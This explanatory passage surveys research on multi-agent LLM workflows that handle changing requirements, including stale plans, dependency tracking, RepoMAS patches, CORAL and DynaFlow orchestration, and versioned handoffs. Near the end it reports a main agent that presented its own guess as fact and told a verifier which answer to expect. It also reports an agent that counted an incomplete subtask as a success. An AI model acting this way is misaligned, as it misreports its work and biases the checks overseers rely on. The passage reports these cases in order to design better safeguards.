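The change should go into the artifact that states the rule, even if the manager noticed the problem in the final product. *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens* (2026) gives the example of a team that has drafted a policy memo on telehealth when it learns that the policy must be budget-neutral in its first year. The team should add this requirement to the criteria for its recommendation, then regenerate the implementation plan, the recommendation and the memo. It can leave the evidence on how patients use telehealth unchanged.

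When a requirement changes, the executor needs an updated plan as well as the new requirement. In *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026), researchers ran 30 workflows in which a requirement changed and no program checked the plan. In 28 of them, the plan was still based on the original requirement. In 15 of those 28, the executor had the revised requirement but followed the old plan and took the wrong action. The researchers' remedy, PlanFence, links each plan to the requirement versions it was based on and compares them with the current versions before the executor acts. It detected every conflict in the 29 trials of each scenario with an outdated plan. Even with up-to-date plans, two of 30 decisions were wrong in a control test where nothing had changed.

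### Deciding what is stale

A program can find outdated work only if the records show which versions each agent used. MetaGPT's agents subscribe to kinds of documents, but as *GRADE* (2026) points out, a subscription doesn't identify the revision an agent read. The research assistant in *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) keeps a more detailed log, which lists each action with a fingerprint (a short code computed from the contents) of every file the action read or wrote. The assistant can then report each file as current, stale or unverified.

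The links also have to be specific. *EA-Graph* (2026) examined software whose outside references changed between handoffs. Tracking dependencies by whole file flagged about 88 of 96 program behaviors as suspect, although the change affected only about 17. Similarly, if the export feature's specification linked to a file with all the account-page code, a change to only the rows would also flag the button's label.

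Links between records identify the work affected by a change more reliably than similar wording does. A search for text about rows could flag an unrelated report and miss a test file that never uses the word. *PACMI* (2026) therefore follows dependencies between an agent's stored memories and labels each one "active", "superseded", "needs verification", or "historical only". The "needs verification" label is useful because work that depends on a changed fact may still be correct.

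Some dependencies never appear in the records. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) lists shared prompts, model updates and hidden database views as examples. If the reviewer's standing instructions mention one row per order, the records will not link the specification to those instructions. *Agent Skills Under Change* (2026) proposes a partial safeguard for updates to agents' stored instructions. After an update, the system reruns the affected tasks and also tasks that the update should not have affected. A failure in the second group can reveal a missing link.

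Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, simulated systems that aren't sure which links in a dependency graph are real. They hid up to 40% of the links and ran 200 simulations at each level. With 40% hidden, a system that treated uncertain links as absent missed 61.7% of the affected items, while one that treated them as real missed none and wrongly included only 0.085 items per run. A third version labeled the uncertain items "unresolved", which avoided both errors but left an average of three items per run to examine.

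The cautious rule added little unnecessary work in this simulation because nearly all the uncertain items really were affected. In EA-Graph's case, tracking by file was also cautious, but about four of every five behaviors it flagged were false alarms. A developer can treat every uncertain item as affected when rerunning a step takes little effort. When a recheck takes a physician's time, it is more useful to label the item "unresolved" so that someone can settle it with a quick look.

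### RepoMAS: issues, patches and partial reruns

*RepoMAS* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these steps in one system. It borrows from open-source software projects, where people report a problem as an issue and propose a patch to fix it. The system keeps a shared draft of the requirements, a graph of subtasks, a graph of agents and a record of which agents own which subtasks. Each subtask is linked to the requirements it must meet.

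When an agent or a check finds a problem, the system records an issue with four fields: its type, the part affected, a description and the supporting evidence. It then drafts a patch, which can change the requirements, the subtasks, the agents and the assignments together. The patch stays separate from the accepted version while a validator compares it with the issue and the evidence. If the validator accepts it, the system reruns

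*V*<sub>re</sub> = *C* ∪ Desc(*C*),

where *C* is the set of subtasks that the patch affects directly and Desc(*C*) is everything that depends on them in the updated graph. The system reuses another result only if its inputs, requirements and agents are the same as before.

The export team's executor could have raised such an issue when it found orders without item lists in the older database. The evidence would be a query showing the empty lists. The patch would add a requirement to rebuild the lists, a subtask for doing so and an agent to own it. The team would then rerun the export of old orders but not the work on the account-page button.

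One real request in the study was for a configurable expiration time for outdated lock files, but it didn't give the option's name, unit or default. RepoMAS inspected the code and then filed an issue. The validator sent back the first patch and accepted the next, which specified the time in seconds and stored it separately for each lock.

This request comes from ProgSpec, the benchmark that Song and colleagues built. It has 270 tasks, 90 each in coding, math and questions about documents, with 1,551 requirements in total. About 46% of the requirements are hidden, meaning an agent can find them only by examining the material or checking its own results. In the score, a hidden requirement counts three times as much as a stated one and one and a half times as much as an implied one.

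With GPT-4o-mini, RepoMAS scored 44.7 out of 100. The best of seven other multi-agent systems, Meta-Agent, scored 42.9, a single agent scored 38.3 and MetaGPT only 8.9. RepoMAS also scored highest on five older benchmarks. Song and colleagues then removed one component at a time:

| Version | ProgSpec | HumanEval (coding) | HotpotQA (multi-step questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepoMAS | 44.7 | 99.2 | 75.5 |
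| Free-form notes instead of structured issues | 30.8 | 84.7 | 68.5 |
| No validation of patches | 33.4 | 84.0 | 59.4 |
| Requirements can change, but not subtasks or agents | 30.3 | 87.8 | 56.4 |
| Whole workflow reruns after a patch | 32.4 | 84.7 | 69.7 |
| Single agent | 38.3 | 87.0 | 68.1 |

Every reduced version scored below the single agent on ProgSpec. The components may depend on one another so closely that removing any one makes the system fail, so the drops don't measure what each would add to another pipeline. The evidence field seems essential, since structured issues without it scored 27.5, less than free-form notes. Letting only the subtasks or only the agents change scored 25.8, worse than freezing both. A plan with new steps and no suitable agents to do them may be harder to carry out than a consistent old plan.

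The advantage shrinks with stronger models. GPT-5.5 scored 92.1 alone and 94.5 in RepoMAS, while the best competing system scored 94.2. GPT-5.5 also graded all the answers, including its own. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, RepoMAS raised the single agent's score from 67.5 to 94.1, but another system reached 94.5.

ProgSpec tests whether agents discover requirements present from the start. No manager withdraws or replaces a requirement during a run, and the coding tasks ask for an implementation plan instead of a working program. The results support adding missing work to a plan, as with the item lists, but they don't show how well RepoMAS would handle the switch from one row per order to one row per item.

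### Letting agents direct the workflow

RepoMAS makes the plan more flexible but keeps a formal procedure for changing it. Ren, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Workflows*, drop most of that procedure. Their system uses CORAL, a toolkit for sending messages between agents. After each reply, an orchestrator decides which agent to contact next and what to ask, without preset rules for the route. It can call on a planner, a web agent, a document agent and a coding agent, which communicate only with the orchestrator.

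The CORAL system and OWL, a system with similar roles and a preset workflow, each attempted 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark. When every agent ran on Grok 4.1 Fast, both systems solved 64.2%. When the workers ran on the weaker GPT-4.1 Mini, the CORAL system solved 63.6% and OWL 55.2%, a difference of 14 tasks.

Judging by the logs, weak workers may have hurt OWL more because it was worse at catching and fixing their mistakes. In one task, a web agent had to list the winners of the television show *Survivor* with their birth dates, but some dates were missing. OWL counted the subtask as a success and continued with the incomplete list. The CORAL orchestrator detected the gap and requested the missing dates. It could also reword an instruction or give a job to another agent, whereas OWL often replanned and repeated finished subtasks. CORAL used slightly more tokens on easy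 tasks but fewer on tasks that took more than about 600,000 tokens.

In *DynaFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a main agent writes a short JavaScript program that sets out which sub-agents to call, what each receives and which calls can run in parallel. After the program runs, the main agent reads the results and can answer or write another program.

Models don't necessarily write workflows well without training. On every benchmark that didn't need web search, Qwen3.5-27B was less accurate when it had to write a workflow than when it answered directly. Li and colleagues then trained the main agent on 2,257 examples from a stronger model, and again on 712 of those chosen for good coordination, while leaving the sub-agents unchanged. When required to use a workflow, the trained system answered 88.1% of 688 questions correctly, compared with 77.2% for the best baseline, in which one agent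 revised its own answers.

Most of that gap comes from web access. DynaFlow could search the web for the 200 questions that required looking up facts, and that baseline couldn't. On the other 488 questions, the scores work out to 90.0% for DynaFlow and 89.1% for the baseline, a difference of four questions. The training covered only the first program for each question, so the main agent was never trained to revise a workflow after seeing results.

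People can still read the traces of both systems. Ren and colleagues used CORAL's logs to classify the orchestrator's decisions, and Li and colleagues reconstructed diagrams of individual runs from DynaFlow's programs and execution records. But the traces answer different questions:

| System | What changed? | Why? | What became stale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepoMAS | The accepted patch | The issue and its evidence | The subtasks selected for a rerun |
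| CORAL | A new instruction in the message history | The orchestrator's message, if it gives a reason | A reader has to infer it |
| DynaFlow | A new program | The earlier results, which a reader has to interpret | A reader has to compare the programs' inputs |

CORAL's single message history is easy to follow in a short task, but in a long one a developer would have to reread much of the conversation to find out whether an early result was still valid. DynaFlow's programs show exactly what each sub-agent was meant to receive, which makes a missing input easier to spot. None of the three studies measured how quickly or accurately a person could find the cause of a failure.

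### Handoffs that point to fixed versions

A team can keep a flexible workflow and still make each handoff precise. To do this, Wang and colleagues specify a handoff record for agents that change engineering models within one company. It names the sender, the receiving role and the task. It also points to fixed versions of the artifacts, the requirements they must meet, the actual change, the evidence, earlier decisions and any unresolved questions. A message can pass these references on but can't alter what they point to.

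The receiving agent has to open the referenced versions and check that they match its task, then recheck the evidence and get its own permission to act. An agent that simulates a new part, for example, doesn't inherit the design agent's permission to change the drawing. If the designer produces version 19 of a part while a simulation of version 18 is running, the results remain a valid record of version 18, but nobody may use them as proof that version 19 works.

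Work already under way needs the same treatment. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends that every update name the version it was based on, so that the system can reject or reconsider a late result instead of keeping whichever result arrives last. This rule also covers a reviewer's verdict on the old code that arrives just after the manager's change.

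Wang and colleagues mostly specified this handoff and barely tested it, running three scripted cases in which a design role passed work to a checking role. The software accepted a valid current reference, rejected an outdated one, and rejected a favorable summary of a part that broke the requirements. No language-model agents worked together in these cases. The tests show that a program can make the comparisons, but not whether agents would fill in the record correctly or how much the extra checks would slow a team down.

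### Added cost and new ways to fail

Song and colleagues report that RepoMAS used more tokens than any system they compared it with, especially on ProgSpec and HumanEval, where it revised and validated most. DynaFlow needs about 69 hours of upfront processing on high-end graphics chips, not counting the work of generating the training examples.

Strict checks can also delay good work. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, the system had to make four observations before accepting a result, and each had a 20% chance of being temporarily unavailable. The system held back 55.5% of the acceptable results, although it accepted all of them once the missing observations became available. Treating missing observations as passes would have avoided the delay, but would have let through 48 of 200 dangerous results.

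Revisions can create more revisions. On ProgSpec's coding tasks, 37.5% of the patches that RepoMAS's validator accepted were bad, and 22.5% broke a requirement that had been satisfied before. These percentages would fit a sample of only 40 accepted patches, so they are rough. Suppose each patch makes *m* further patches necessary on average. One original issue then leads to

1 + *m* + *m*² + … = 1/(1 − *m*)

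patches in total, as long as *m* is below 1. If every bad patch needs one more, *m* is 0.375 and an issue takes 1.6 patches on average. At *m* = 0.9 it takes ten, and at 1 or more the revisions never end.

A limit on rounds or time can stop the loop before the problem is solved. RepoMAS allows three rounds by default, and CORAL's orchestrator must submit its best answer after 30 minutes. A pipeline that reaches such a limit should give a person the list of open issues along with the result, or the unfinished change will look complete.

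An agent that writes the workflow can also bias the checks. Li and colleagues found programs in which the main agent presented its own guess as an established fact, or told a verifier which answer to expect. They removed such examples from the second round of training. So if a pipeline rewrites its plan during a run, the agent that proposes the change shouldn't be the only one to write the reviewer's instructions.

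Updating a record can also make unchanged work look repaired. Wang and colleagues ran 15 test cases on six computer models of a metal bracket. In three of the cases, the mounting holes were too close to the edge. The researchers changed the planned hole positions to acceptable ones and ran the evaluation again without rebuilding the model. The software approved all three, although the holes in the model were still 2.8 millimeters from the edge, less than the 4-millimeter minimum.

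The same could happen if the export team changed the specification to one row per item and marked the coding step as finished. The orchestrator should remove the stale label only when it has a new version of the code and a passing test recorded against that code and version 2 of the specification.
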